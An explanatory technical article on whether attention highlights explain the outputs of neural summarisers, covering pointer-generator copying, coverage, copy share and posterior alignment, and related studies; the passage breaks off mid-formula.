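# Attention weights as an explanation of neural summarisers: what highlighted source words show

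## How a neural summariser works and what a highlighted source word stands for

A neural summariser is a neural network that takes a text, the source, and writes a shorter version of it word by word. Most such networks use attention. Before writing each new word, the network gives every position in the source a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average over the source. A program can display these weights by shading the source, so that when a reader points at a word in the summary, the source words with the largest weights darken. Tool builders have presented the dark words to researchers, financial readers and legal editors as more or less the reason for the summary word. Whether they are the reason depends on what the network does with the weights before it produces the word.

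*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) distinguishes two broad approaches to summarising. An extractive summariser copies passages, usually whole sentences, from the source. An abstractive one may use words and phrases that the source does not contain, as people do when they write an abstract. Extractive summaries hardly need highlights, because anyone can find each sentence with a text search. Readers want more help with the new words in an abstractive summary, which they can't find by searching the source.

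The distinction between extractive and abstractive summarisers is blurry in practice. The best model in the 2017 paper, the pointer-generator network, is abstractive by design, yet it copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, against 1.3% for the human-written summaries. With about 21.5 million parameters, it is tiny by 2026 standards, but its arithmetic fits on a page, and several later highlighting tools use it or a model derived from it. The language models that write summaries today still compute many weighted averages of this kind for every word.

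### One decoding step

One example source begins with a sentence from See and colleagues' conference slides, "Germany emerge victorious in 2-0 win against Argentina on Saturday". Its summary, "Germany beat Argentina 2-0", uses the word "beat", which does not occur in that sentence.

The network processes text as tokens, which in this model are words and punctuation marks. The first part, the encoder, goes through the source tokens and produces one vector $h_i$, the encoder state, for each position $i$. The encoder here is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes the text once from the left and once from the right, keeping a running memory each time. The state at "victorious" therefore also holds information about the neighbouring words. The second part, the decoder, writes the summary. At step $t$ it takes the word it has just written as input and updates its own vector, the decoder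 state $s_t$.

Suppose the decoder has written "Germany". It first computes a score for every source position:

$$e_i^t = v^\top \tanh(b_{\text{attn}} + W_s s_t + W_h h_i)$$

Here $v$, $W_h$, $W_s$ and $b_{\text{attn}}$ are parameters that training has set. The score depends on the encoder state at that position and on the decoder state at that moment, so the same source word can score high for one summary word and low for the next. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

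$$a_i^t = \frac{\exp(e_i^t)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j^t)}$$

Softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1. Only differences between scores matter, and a word that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. If the ten words above had scores of 3 for "victorious", 2 for "win", 1 for "Germany", "emerge", "2-0" and "Argentina", and 0 for the other four, "victorious" would get a weight of about 0.47 and "win" about 0.17, while the other eight words would share a little over a third. Weights in a real article are usually far smaller. If the network spread its attention evenly over 400 tokens, each would get 0.0025, so a word with a weight of 0.05 has twenty times the even share.

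The weights then mix the encoder states into a single vector, the context vector:

$$h_t^* = \sum_i a_i^t h_i$$

Finally the decoder joins the context vector to its own state and passes the pair through two linear layers and another softmax:

$$P_{\text{vocab}} = \text{softmax}(V'(V[s_t, h_t^*] + b) + b')$$

The result is the vocabulary distribution, which gives a probability for each of the 50,000 words in the model's vocabulary. If the model works as intended, "beat" gets a high probability. The pointer-generator can also copy words from the source, using the attention weights as copying probabilities, but it can copy "beat" only if the word appears elsewhere in the article.

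An attention weight is a mixing proportion for encoder states. See and colleagues describe the weights as something that "tells the decoder where to look", and most displays rely on that picture, but the formulas give reasons for caution. Each weight applies to the state at a position, and that state already blends several words. The decoder state $s_t$ enters the last formula alongside the context vector, and no attention weight measures its contribution. Because the weights must sum to 1, a display always shades something in the source, even when the decoder could have finished a stock phrase without it. Training does not correct for any of this. In the basic attention model, the training loss is $-\log P(w_t^*)$, where $w_t^*$ is the word in the human-written summary, and it rewards the network for making that word probable by any means.

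The "beat" example comes from a schematic diagram. In its caption, See and colleagues write only that the model "may attend" to "victorious" and "win" when it produces the word. Their trained model did write "manchester united beat aston villa 3-1" from an article containing the phrase "3-1 win over aston villa". But they point out that the training data contain many sports stories whose summaries follow the pattern "X beat Y" with a score and a day, and they suggest this may be why the model paraphrases most confidently in such stories. If so, a fair part of the reason for "beat" lies in the training data, which highlighting source words cannot show.

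The CNN/Daily Mail collection has 287,226 training pairs, each consisting of a news article (781 tokens on average) and a summary of three or four sentences. XSum (short for Extreme Summarization), the other standard news collection, pairs each BBC article with a one-sentence summary, which requires more rewording. Researchers usually score a summariser with ROUGE, which counts the single words and word pairs its summary shares with a human-written one and measures their longest common sequence of words. ROUGE compares only the two summaries, so a high score is not evidence of which source words the network used.

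### What the displays shade

Abigail See, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, published *Attention Visualizer* on the code-hosting site GitHub under the account name abisee. When the user hovers over a summary word in the browser, the tool displays the source as a heatmap of the attention weights for that step. For pointer-generator networks, it also displays each summary word's generation probability, $p_{\text{gen}}$, which runs from 0 when the model copies to 1 when it generates from its vocabulary. If the network received only the first part of an article, the tool marks where the input stopped, so that readers can distinguish text the network never received from text it processed and gave little weight.

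Colours are easy to get wrong here. The tool's documentation names none. The appendix of the 2017 paper does have a colour key, but it belongs to the printed examples: there the depth of green stands for $p_{\text{gen}}$ on the summary words, and the depth of yellow for the final value of "coverage" on the source words. Coverage is the sum of the attention weights over all steps so far,

$$c^t = \sum_{t'=0}^{t-1} a^{t'}$$

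so over a 56-word summary the yellow values add up to 56, and a deep yellow word does not belong to any particular summary word. The model behind those examples also had an extra term in its training loss, $\sum_i \min(a_i^t, c_i^t)$, which penalises attention to places that have already had some. See and colleagues added it to stop the model repeating itself, and it works well for that. It also means that training moved the weights around for a purpose that has little to do with accounting for the next word.

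Other tools show more than the weights from a single step. *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) extends See's tool to the transformer, a design that stacks layers of attention. Each layer has several parallel units, called heads, with their own weights. Users choose which layer and head to look at, and can also see the weights added up over the whole summary.

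Thomson Reuters added attention highlights to court documents in CourtWire, a service that helps legal researchers discover new cases. According to Cechmanek's *Pointer Generator Summarisation and Explainability for Legal Documents*, the highlights were meant to increase explainability. In *Towards Explainable AI*, Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) tested such highlights with the company's legal editors. They averaged each source word's attention weight over all the words of the summary, smoothed the result over a five-word window, and rescaled it so that the lowest value in each document became 0 and the highest became 1. Every document therefore has some text highlighted at full strength, even if its attention weights were nearly equal. The network processed only the first 4,800 tokens of a case, and the researchers set the values for all later text to 0.

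Shading is most loosely linked to the summary in *Towards Human-Centered Summarization* (2021), where Passali, Gidiotis and colleagues built an interface for financial news on PEGASUS, a transformer with 16 encoder layers of 16 heads each. They shade the source by the encoder's self-attention, the weights that source positions give to one another, averaged over all 256 heads. A word that many other source words attend to appears dark. They write that the mechanism offers "an implicit explanation" of what drives the model, and that the highlights give a glimpse of where it focuses when it generates the summary. But users can open this display before they request a summary, and if they then choose a different decoding method (the rule for picking words from the probabilities), the summary may change while the shading stays the same. The shading therefore can't explain why the summary has one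 word rather than another, though it may well describe something about how the encoder processes the article.

*SummVis* (Vig, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that compares a summary with its source without using the summariser's network. The tool underlines, in matching colours, word sequences that the two texts share. It puts new words in bold, with new names in red, and adds a dotted underline to any summary word that is close in meaning to some source word. It measures closeness by cosine similarity between embeddings, vectors that place words of related meaning near each other. Because the tool needs only the two texts, its links would look the same if a different model or a journalist had written the same summary, and it also accepts human-written summaries. Vig and colleagues call the comparison "model-agnostic" and contrast it with earlier tools that align summary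 and source by attention.

For "Germany beat Argentina 2-0", SummVis would set "beat" in bold as a new word and might well link it to "win". An attention display might also darken "win". The two displays would then match, although the attention display relies on a weight inside a network and SummVis relies on the ordinary meanings of "beat" and "win".

### What a reader may conclude from a highlight

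When "victorious" darkens under "beat", a reader can draw at least three conclusions, and they need different evidence.

- Weight: the network gave this source word a large share of its attention when it wrote "beat".
- Dependence: without this source word the network would have written something else, or would at least have given "beat" a lower probability.
- Support: the source bears out that Germany beat Argentina.

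If the tool shows the raw attention weights from a single step, a highlighted source word is by definition one that received a high weight. This conclusion is less certain if the tool averages, smooths or rescales the weights. To test whether the network's choice of "beat" depends on the highlighted word, someone has to change the source, run the network again and see whether the probability of "beat" changes. A person can check whether the article supports the summary by reading both, without using the network.

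A heavily shaded word may not have been needed for the output, and the shading can look right even when the summary is wrong. If "victorious" is deleted, the sentence still says that Germany had a "2-0 win", so the model may still write "beat" just as confidently, however dark the shading on "victorious" was. A model that has learnt the pattern of sports reports might write "beat" from two team names and a score, in which case the source would support the word but neither shaded word would have been needed. One of the errors on See and colleagues' slides is "Germany beat Argentina 3-2", which an attention model without the copying route can produce when the true score is missing from its vocabulary. Such a model could put nearly all its weight on "2-0" and still get the score wrong, and a reader who looked only at the shading would not notice the error.

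Similarity links don't establish support either. In an example from Vig and colleagues, one model invented the name "David". When compared with the human-written summary, "David" scored 0.28 because of its closeness to "Timothy", while the correct word "man" in another model's summary scored 0.21.

Researchers have terms for these distinctions but use them inconsistently. An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what the model's computation depended on. It is plausible if a person finds it convincing, even if it is unfaithful. A summary is supported if the source confirms its claims. When a model makes a mistake, a highlight that correctly marks the words the model relied on is faithful, even though the summary is unsupported.

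A pilot study by Norkute and colleagues shows how much plausible highlights can influence people. It had only two participants, both editors with more than ten years on the editorial tool, who corrected machine-written summaries of court cases. The median case took them 83 seconds with attention highlights and 148 without. Highlights from a formula that matched overlapping language saved almost no time (118 seconds against 120). Both editors reported more confidence in the summaries when they had the attention highlights. One of them had seen pale blue all over a case and no mention of injuries, and reasoned that "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". Attention weights are poor evidence for that conclusion, because it concerns what the summary left out. In another case the summary described an insurance dispute as a car accident, but the editor found the highlighted text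 mostly right and used it to correct the mistake.

The time saving is probably less solid than it looks. In the second round, one editor working without highlights took a median of 72 seconds a case, about the same as that editor had taken with attention highlights in the first round (73 seconds), though the cases were different. Norkute and colleagues also conclude that the attention highlights represented the model's decision making more closely than the overlap highlights did. They base this on the scores having come from the model, and did not test it. The attention highlights also used many shades across the document, while the overlap method marked a passage or two in a single shade. The study did not include equally rich shading unconnected to the network, such as shading by word frequency, which would have helped separate the effect of the shading from the effect of the connection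 to the network.

The word "faithful" has two meanings in this literature. Vig and colleagues apply it to summaries, where a model does well if it can "faithfully retain information present in the document". Baan and colleagues, writing about the same task, apply it to explanations and ask how accurately an explanation reflects the actual mechanics of the model. A paper that reports "more faithful" summaries may therefore provide no evidence on whether its highlights can be trusted, and vice versa. The safest convention is to keep "faithful" for explanations and to call a summary supported or unsupported.

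Since 2019 researchers have argued in print over whether attention counts as an explanation at all. For summarisers, Baan and colleagues ask whether an attention distribution must have a causal relationship with the output before anyone uses it for transparency, or whether it is enough that the model learnt that distribution. Inspecting the weights is sufficient under the second condition, but only an experiment on the network can show the causal relationship that the first requires.

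## Copied words: attention as part of the output probability

For words that a pointer-generator network copies, part of the causal question has an answer on paper. The attention weight on a copied word is one of the numbers the model adds up to get that word's probability, so it takes no experiment to establish that the weight matters there. See and colleagues add two terms. If $A(w)$ is the total of the attention weights at every position where the word $w$ stands in the source, the word's probability is

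$$P(w) = P_{\text{vocab}}(w)\, p_{\text{gen}} + A(w)\,(1 - p_{\text{gen}})$$

The first term, for generating the word, is its probability in the vocabulary distribution multiplied by the generation probability, $p_{\text{gen}}$. The second term, for copying the word, is the total attention on it multiplied by $1 - p_{\text{gen}}$.

Each summary word can be any of the 50,000 vocabulary words or any other word in the article. Copying assigns probability only to words in the article, and generating only to words in the vocabulary. In See and colleagues' diagram, the score in "Germany beat Argentina 2-0" is outside the vocabulary, so it can reach the summary only by being copied.

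The model uses $p_{\text{gen}}$ to blend a distribution over the vocabulary with one over the article's words, then picks a word from the blend. Most words that occur in both the article and the vocabulary get some probability from each distribution. People call $p_{\text{gen}}$ a switch, which is a little misleading because the model has no separate step in which it chooses to copy.

### What sets the switch

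The model computes the switch afresh at every step:

$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma(w_{h^*}^\top h_t^* + w_s^\top s_t + w_x^\top x_t + b_{\text{ptr}})$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here, $p_{\text{gen}}$ is computed from the context vector $h_t^*$, the decoder state $s_t$ and the vector $x_t$ for the word that the decoder has just written. All three exist before the model picks the next word, so $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the same for every word the model might write at that step. The copying mechanism adds only 1,153 parameters to the network.

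Nobody labels the training data with the words to copy. Some earlier systems trained their pointers to act only on names or on words outside the vocabulary, but See and colleagues let the network work out for itself when copying pays. The training loss is still $-\log P(w_t^*)$ for the human's word $w_t^*$, but $P$ is now the blend. Differentiating with respect to the switch gives

$$\frac{\partial \log P(w_t^*)}{\partial p_{\text{gen}}} = \frac{P_{\text{vocab}}(w_t^*) - A(w_t^*)}{P(w_t^*)}$$

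so training pushes the switch towards whichever route gave the human's word the higher probability. The same loss also acts on the attention weights directly. Whenever the human's word occurs in the article, moving attention onto it raises $P(w_t^*)$ through the second term. The basic attention model has no such incentive, and this is one reason to trust the weights more on the copying route.

The model also uses these weights to mix the context vector. See and colleagues considered a separate distribution for each use, as in an earlier system called CopyNet, but judged that one was enough because the two uses are so similar in purpose. Boutkan, Rau and colleagues (2019) disagree in *Point-less*. They argue that a pointer should attend only to the word it is about to copy, while a generator might need to attend to several words at once or to the grammar of the sentence. They gave the generator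 three more sets of attention weights and kept the first set shared with the pointer. They wanted the summaries to contain more new word sequences, but the change didn't achieve this. That result doesn't settle whether one set of weights can explain both uses.

### Coverage and the words the model has already used

The attention weights also depend on the coverage vector $c^t$, the running sum of past attention. See and colleagues add the term $w_c c_i^t$ to the sum inside the tanh when computing the attention scores.

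Coverage is zero for every source word at the first step. If the word "2-0" receives a weight of 0.3 at the first step and 0.5 at the second, its coverage at the third step is 0.8. The learnt vector $w_c$ determines how much that coverage changes the word's attention score, and the extra loss term trains the model to lower that score. If "2-0" receives another 0.4 at the third step, the penalty is $\min(0.4, 0.8) = 0.4$, whereas the same weight on a word the model has not yet attended to adds no penalty.

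See and colleagues tried feeding in the running sum without the penalty and saw no discernible drop in repetition. Using coverage from the start of training interfered with learning to summarise, so they added both parts for the last 3,000 iterations, about 1% of the training. The penalty fell from about 0.5 to about 0.2 per step during that time.

With coverage, a word may be pale in a highlight because the model has already attended to it, even if it is highly relevant to the next summary word. The same weights serve as copying probabilities, so coverage also changes what the model is likely to copy. For example, if the model attended heavily to a surname while writing the first sentence of the summary, it may be less likely to copy that surname in the second.

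The benefit of coverage depends on the data. In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) trained a pointer-generator on XSum, a collection of one-sentence BBC summaries. They left coverage out because it slightly lowered the ROUGE score and made the model's fabrications worse. For one article, the model without coverage repeated "binge-watch" over and over, while the model with coverage produced a sentence about "the collins english media recorder of the year list", which is less repetitive but still nonsense.

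### The copy share

Once the model has emitted a word, anyone with access to its numbers can work out how much of the word's probability came through copying. Dividing the second term of the mixture by the whole gives the copy share:

$$\text{copy share}(w) = \frac{(1 - p_{\text{gen}})\, A(w)}{P(w)}$$

A word can get most of its probability from copying even when the switch, $p_{\text{gen}}$, favours generating. Suppose $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.9, so that a display of the switch would mark the word as generated. If the vocabulary distribution gives the word 0.01 and the attention on its occurrences in the source totals 0.6, generating contributes $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ and copying contributes $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. The word's probability is then 0.069, and 87% of it comes from copying.

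| Invented case | $p_{\text{gen}}$ | $P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$ | $A(w)$ | $P(w)$ | Copy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch near "generate", word mostly copied | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.069 | 87% |
| Switch near "copy", word mostly generated | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.196 | 8% |
| Word outside the vocabulary | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Word absent from the source | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |

A word with a probability of 0.069 would rarely appear in a summary, but the mismatch doesn't depend on the probability being that low. With a switch of 0.6, a vocabulary probability of 0.02 and attention of 0.9, the word has a total probability of 0.372, 97% of which comes from copying.

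The odds form makes the reason plain:

$$\frac{\text{copied}}{\text{generated}} = \frac{1 - p_{\text{gen}}}{p_{\text{gen}}} \times \frac{A(w)}{P_{\text{vocab}}(w)}$$

The first factor is the odds of copying over generating before the model picks a word. The second is the probability the copying route gave the chosen word, divided by the probability the generating route gave it. In the 87% case, the initial odds are nine to one for generating, but the copying route gave the word sixty times the probability, so the final odds are about 6.7 to one for copying. This is Bayes' theorem, with the switch as the prior and the copy share as the posterior.

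The two quantities are easy to confuse. Boutkan and colleagues write that the generator contributes on average only 17% of the final output probability, which matches See and colleagues' mean for the switch. The generator does contribute exactly $p_{\text{gen}}$ of the total probability across all the words the model might have written, but its share of the probability of the word actually written can be anything from none to all.

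When a word occurs more than once in the source, the copy share divides among the occurrences in proportion to their attention weights. If the total weight of 0.6 in the 87% case were split into 0.45 on one occurrence and 0.15 on another, they would account for about 65% and 22% of the probability. See and colleagues add the weights up because they observed that their model often copies a word while attending to several occurrences of it. Highlighting only the occurrence with the largest weight would understate the copying.

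The copy share is a faithful explanation only of the final addition, where it gives the exact proportion of the word's probability that comes from the copying term. In the 87% case, removing that term and holding everything else fixed would lower the probability from 0.069 to 0.009. Whether the model would then have written a different word also depends on the probabilities of the competing words. The copy share also leaves out the attention weights' influence on $P_{\text{vocab}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ through the context vector.

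The copy share also counts only exact matches. *Improving Latent Alignment in Text Summarization by Generalizing the Pointer Generator* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a summary word "closes" that corresponds to "closure" in the source. A standard pointer can't produce "closes" from "closure", so the copy share of "closes" is zero unless that exact word occurs in the article. The paper's alternative model points at a source word and then edits it by adding a learnt vector that represents a relation such as noun to verb. In one example, the model points at "jordan 's" with a probability of 0.993 and writes "jordanian". The model can also make wrong edits, as when it turned "death row" into "deaths row".

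Shen and colleagues' "pointing ratio" uses the same formula as the copy share, averaged over the test data. On CNN/Daily Mail and on Gigaword, a collection that pairs the first sentences of news stories with their headlines, more than 60% of the words in their editing model's summaries could come from pointing. On XSum the ratio was below 40%. They conclude that many words in XSum summaries need abstraction or inference and don't correspond to any single source word.

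A model with a low copy share may still be copying words from the source. Shen and colleagues split rare words into smaller pieces so that no word lay outside the vocabulary, then compared a pointer-generator with a plain attention model. On CNN/Daily Mail, the pointer-generator scored 40.03 on single-word ROUGE and the plain model scored 39.79. On XSum, the plain model was ahead by 0.03. They take this to suggest that a plain attention model can learn most copying by itself. Because such a model has no separate copying mechanism, it would copy through the context vector and the vocabulary distribution, and every copied word would have a copy share of zero.

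### Which source word belongs to a summary word

Attention weights come out of the computation before the model has chosen a word. A tool that highlights the source afterwards can do better, because it knows what the word turned out to be. Shen and colleagues apply Bayes' theorem to get a posterior alignment, a revised weight for each source position given the emitted word. For position $i$ it comes to

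$$\frac{p_{\text{gen}} P_{\text{vocab}}(w)}{P(w)}\, a_i^t \;+\; \frac{(1 - p_{\text{gen}})\, a_i^t\, [w_i = w]}{P(w)}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the source word at that position is the emitted word and 0 otherwise. The generated portion of the probability keeps the original attention weights, and the copied portion goes entirely to the places where the word stands.

Suppose the switch is at 0.5 and the model writes "Argentina", which has a vocabulary probability of 0.01. "Argentina" has an attention weight of 0.3, but "against", the word just before it, has 0.5, so a plain attention display would show "against" as the darkest word. The copying route contributes 0.15 to the probability of "Argentina" and the generating route contributes 0.005, so copying accounts for about 97% of the total. The posterior weight of "Argentina" is then about 0.98 and that of "against" about 0.02.

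Shen and colleagues checked alignments against human judgement by annotating 100 article and summary pairs from DUC 2004, a set of human-written news summaries. For each summary word with an identifiable counterpart in the source, they recorded that counterpart and checked whether models trained on Gigaword gave it the highest weight.

| Model | Precision from attention | Precision from the posterior |
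|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 0.361 | – |
| Pointer-generator | 0.435 | 0.512 |
| Editing model | 0.533 | 0.628 |

The posterior is clearly the better guide, and computing it takes only a little extra arithmetic. But for the pointer-generator it still picks the wrong source word almost half the time, on text where many words are simple copies or paraphrases. The benchmark also measures agreement with people about which words correspond, which is close to plausibility. A model that relied on an odd source word would therefore score lower if its alignment correctly showed that. For the generated portion, the formula also assumes that the attention weight is the alignment.

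### Why the pointer landed where it did

Even a copy share of 100% doesn't explain why the model attended to the words it copied. If the model copies "2-0" with that share, all of the word's probability came from the place or places where "2-0" appears in the article. The neighbouring source words, the summary so far, coverage and the pattern of sports summaries in the training data may all have influenced the attention, but we can't tell from the weight which of them did.

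The omission matters because copying often fails when the model chooses where to copy from. In *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019) attribute factual errors in grammatical pointer-generator summaries to attention moving wrongly from one part of the article to another. The resulting sentence can be false even though every word in it comes from the article.

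A summary from See and colleagues' model without coverage shows how this can happen. The article reports that Andy Murray "came close to giving himself some extra preparation time for his wedding", meaning that he nearly lost a tennis match. A later sentence says he reached the semi-finals, "but not before getting a scare" from Dominic Thiem. The summary states that Murray came close to giving himself extra preparation for his wedding "before getting a scare" from Thiem, which puts the scare after the near-defeat it had caused. Both source sentences contain "before", and the summary switches from one to the other at that word. Every word in the summary occurs in the article, so a highlight under "scare" could correctly mark the place the model copied from, and a reader checking word by word would find nothing wrong.

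An example from Shen and colleagues is harder to classify as copying or generation. The source is about a woman who had accused the British queen's representative in Australia of rape, and whose surviving relatives want to withdraw her lawsuit. In the pointer-generator's summary, they become the representative's relatives. Shen and colleagues trace the error to the words "of british", where they interpret the pointing probabilities as a switch from copying to generation. But both words appear in the source, so a text search would classify them as copied.

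### How much the model copies

See and colleagues report that the mean of $p_{\text{gen}}$ rises during training from about 0.30 to about 0.53, so the network first learns mostly to copy and later to generate about half the time. On test articles the mean drops to 0.17. They attribute this gap to the help the decoder gets in training, when its input at each step is the previous word of the human-written summary. At test time its input is the last word it produced itself. If it has just copied three words in a row, copying the next source word is probably the easiest way to continue.

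Other groups found a similar gap. Boutkan and colleagues retrained the model and got 0.54 in training and 0.18 at test. In *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) ran the released model on 500 validation articles and got 0.24 with coverage and 0.26 without.

Boutkan and colleagues suspected a second cause. They reasoned that the network learns to copy early in training, and that the generator is then never trained enough. To train it more, they fixed the switch at 1 throughout a randomly chosen fifth of the training cases. This raised the mean switch value in training but not at test, which is some evidence against their explanation. Adding a direct penalty on copying to the loss did raise it at test, and the summaries contained more new phrases but had a slightly lower ROUGE score. A designer can evidently shift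 the balance between copying and generating quite far without changing the task.

Wilber and colleagues have the most detailed measurements. They recorded the switch, the vocabulary distribution and the copy distribution for every word in the test summaries. The mean switch value was 0.204 on CNN/Daily Mail, using See and colleagues' released model, and 0.828 on XSum, using a model that Wilber and colleagues trained. The XSum model works almost like a plain attention model and copies only in cases such as the name of a rollercoaster, "smiler", or the start of a quotation. A highlight will therefore often mark a copied word in the CNN/Daily Mail model but seldom in the XSum model, although their architectures are almost the same.

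Even the mean switch of 0.204 overstates how much ordinary text the CNN/Daily Mail model generates, because it includes sentence-final punctuation, which had a mean switch of 0.915. This punctuation makes up 5% of the tokens but 22.1% of the sum of all switch values. Without it, the mean falls to about 0.17. Among tokens with a switch above 0.95, 92.1% were sentence-final punctuation.

To find out what goes with a high or low switch, Wilber and colleagues fitted linear models to predict it from several groups of features. These were the word's part of speech, the entropy of the model's own two distributions, the entropy of three separate language models, and two measures of syntax (the word's depth in the sentence's parse tree and its distance in the tree from the previous word). Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one word has all the probability and highest when every word is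 equally likely. The table gives the share of the switch's variance that each group accounts for.

| Features | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 59.3% | 23.0% |
| Entropy of the summariser's two distributions | 27.4% | 47.6% |
| Syntax | 20.4% | 4.9% |
| Entropy of separate language models | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| All together | 64.8% | 54.7% |

The groups overlap, so the rows add up to more than the totals. In the CNN/Daily Mail model, full stops, commas and colons are associated with generating, and currency signs, numbers and proper nouns with copying. The switch also tends to be higher at the boundaries between phrases, which fits See and colleagues' impression that the model generates at the joins between copied fragments.

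These are correlations. The best predictor, the word's part of speech, can't directly cause the switch's value, because the model sets the switch before it picks the word. Presumably the decoder state at the end of a clause both raises the switch and makes a full stop likely.

See and colleagues also wrote that the switch is highest "at times of uncertainty", but the entropies qualify this. On CNN/Daily Mail, the switch has a correlation of −0.47 with the entropy of the vocabulary distribution, so the model tends to generate more when that entropy is low. Its correlation with the entropy of the copy distribution is only 0.12. On XSum the two figures are −0.55 and 0.54. Generation thus tends to increase with uncertainty about what to copy, though only weakly in the CNN/Daily Mail model, which copies most. Wilber and colleagues suggest that generation sometimes breaks ties in the copy distribution.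 In a summary about the footballer Raheem Sterling, the words with a high switch and an uncertain copy distribution included "has", "managed" and "sterling", each of which occurs several times in the article.

The model often reproduces the article's wording even when the switch, $p_{\text{gen}}$, is high. Wilber and colleagues looked at five-word sequences ending in sentence-final punctuation, counting the punctuation mark as a word. In the model's summaries, 52% of these also occurred in the article, against 12% in the human-written ones. In the matching sequences, the vocabulary supplied the full stop, but the article had one in the same place. More generally, they observe that a high switch often yields the next word of a phrase the model is already copying, so a reader who takes a high $p_{\text{gen}}$ to mean that the model is using its own words will often be wrong.

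### Forcing the model to generate

Wilber and colleagues went on to intervene in the CNN/Daily Mail model. They wanted to know whether it copies because it prefers to or because it can't do much else. While it was writing, they replaced the switch with

$$p_{\text{gen}}^* = p_{\min} + (1 - p_{\min})\, p_{\text{gen}}$$

which raises the lowest possible value from 0 to $p_{\min}$. At $p_{\min} = 0$ the model runs as trained. At 1 the copying term disappears and every copy share is zero.

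The summary of the Sterling article changed little up to 0.5. It still began "raheem sterling has admitted he is not ready to sign a new contract", a clause from the article with its end cut off. At 0.75, "contract" became "deal" and "managed just six goals" became "scored just six premier league goals". A later sentence wrongly gave the number as three. At 1, the summary opened with "man utd face manchester city in the premier league on saturday", which has no basis in the article. It then mentioned a 19-year-old (Sterling was 20) and ended with an invitation to click for the latest football news.

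The output can stay the same until $p_{\min}$ is quite high because a sharply focused copy distribution can outweigh a spread-out vocabulary distribution, even when the switch gives it the smaller part of the blend. In an invented example, the trained switch is 0.2, "contract" has attention of 0.9 and a vocabulary probability of 0.1, and "deal" has no attention and a vocabulary probability of 0.4. With $p_{\min}$ at 0.5, the switch becomes 0.6, and "contract" is still more probable than "deal", by 0.42 to 0.24. With $p_{\min}$ at 0.75, the switch becomes 0.8, and "deal" is more probable, by 0.32 to 0.26.

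This is causal evidence that copying affects the summary. In this model, most of the connection between the summary and the article appears to depend on it. Even with $p_{\min}$ at 1, the model still computes attention over the Sterling article at every step, because it needs the context vector. A display of those weights would therefore have darkened some of the article's words for the output "manchester city", and the highlighting would have looked much like any other.

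Wilber and colleagues show results for only three randomly selected CNN/Daily Mail articles and don't count errors. The summaries also break down at different points. For an article about the fashion model Bella Hadid, the summary was already repeating itself at 0.5, and at 1 it was full of the marker for an unknown word, because the generator can't produce names outside its vocabulary. The intervention also tests the network under conditions that never occurred in training, when it could always use the pointer for difficult words. A generator trained without a pointer might do better, although See and colleagues' baseline without one also made many factual errors.

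Weber and colleagues shifted the balance more gently, by penalising low values of the switch during the search for the best summary and leaving the trained network unchanged. The proportion of 25-word sequences in the summaries that also appeared in their articles fell from 28.72% to 3.93%. Replacing the copy weights while leaving the switch alone would instead test whether it matters which source words the pointer gives most weight to.

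### Summarisers without a switch

The language models that write summaries in 2026 have no explicit switch of this kind. They draw every token from a single distribution over a vocabulary of word pieces. Although a designer can turn one attention head of a transformer into a copying route, the usual models don't have one. They still copy words from the source, but their output formula has no separate term for copying.

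Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, looked for a substitute signal in two pretrained summarisers of that time, PEGASUS and BART, which have no explicit copy operation either. They sorted the models' choices by whether the word pair just completed occurs in the source, and for each choice computed the entropy of the model's prediction,

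$$H = -\sum_i P(x_i) \log P(x_i)$$

over the most probable words that together make up 95% of the probability. On CNN/Daily Mail the median entropy was 0.95 for word pairs from the source and 2.27 for new ones. An entropy of 0.95 corresponds to an even choice among about 2.6 words, and 2.27 to one among about 9.7. On XSum the medians lay closer together, at 1.20 and 1.75.

Entropy also changes within a sentence. On CNN/Daily Mail it starts high and drops below 2 after the first fifth of the tokens. Xu and colleagues describe the model as making a few uncertain choices to settle on a source sentence and then copying the rest with confidence. On XSum the entropy falls considerably only after about four fifths of the sentence. The most confident stretches tend to be short factual units, such as "16 felony counts", in which no word had an entropy above 0.07.

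Xu and colleagues then added up the attention weights from all heads and layers. They first discarded the 5% of source tokens that drew attention at the most steps, since many heads attend to full stops and end markers whatever the model is writing. For each emitted word, they summed the attention on all its occurrences in the source, the same sum that the pointer-generator uses as a copying probability. When the prediction was confident, attention concentrated on source occurrences of the word the decoder had just written and the word it was about to write. They suggest that the model may use the previous word to find its place in the source and then "read off" the next one.

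That would make BART's attention behave like a pointer even though the model wasn't built with one, but the evidence is correlational. In a pointer-generator, the summed weight is part of the word's probability, while in BART it only accompanies a confident prediction. Xu and colleagues write that the spread of attention is probably not causing the confidence. Low entropy can also occur without copying. They mention "York" after "New" as an easy prediction, perhaps because the model copies it from the document. But a language model would be confident of "York" in most contexts, whether or not the article mentioned the city, so low entropy doesn't show that the word was copied.

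## Generated words: what an attention weight measures and what reaches the output without it

When a summariser generates "beat" from its vocabulary instead of copying it from the article, attention affects the word's probability only through the context vector, which enters the output layers along with the decoder state. A darkly highlighted source word can therefore have little effect on that probability, and a faintly highlighted one can have a large effect.

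Both output layers in See and colleagues' network are linear, so we can multiply them out. Before the last softmax, the score of a vocabulary word $w$ is

$$\ell_t(w) = g_w^\top s_t + \sum_i a_i^t\,(u_w^\top h_i) + k_w$$

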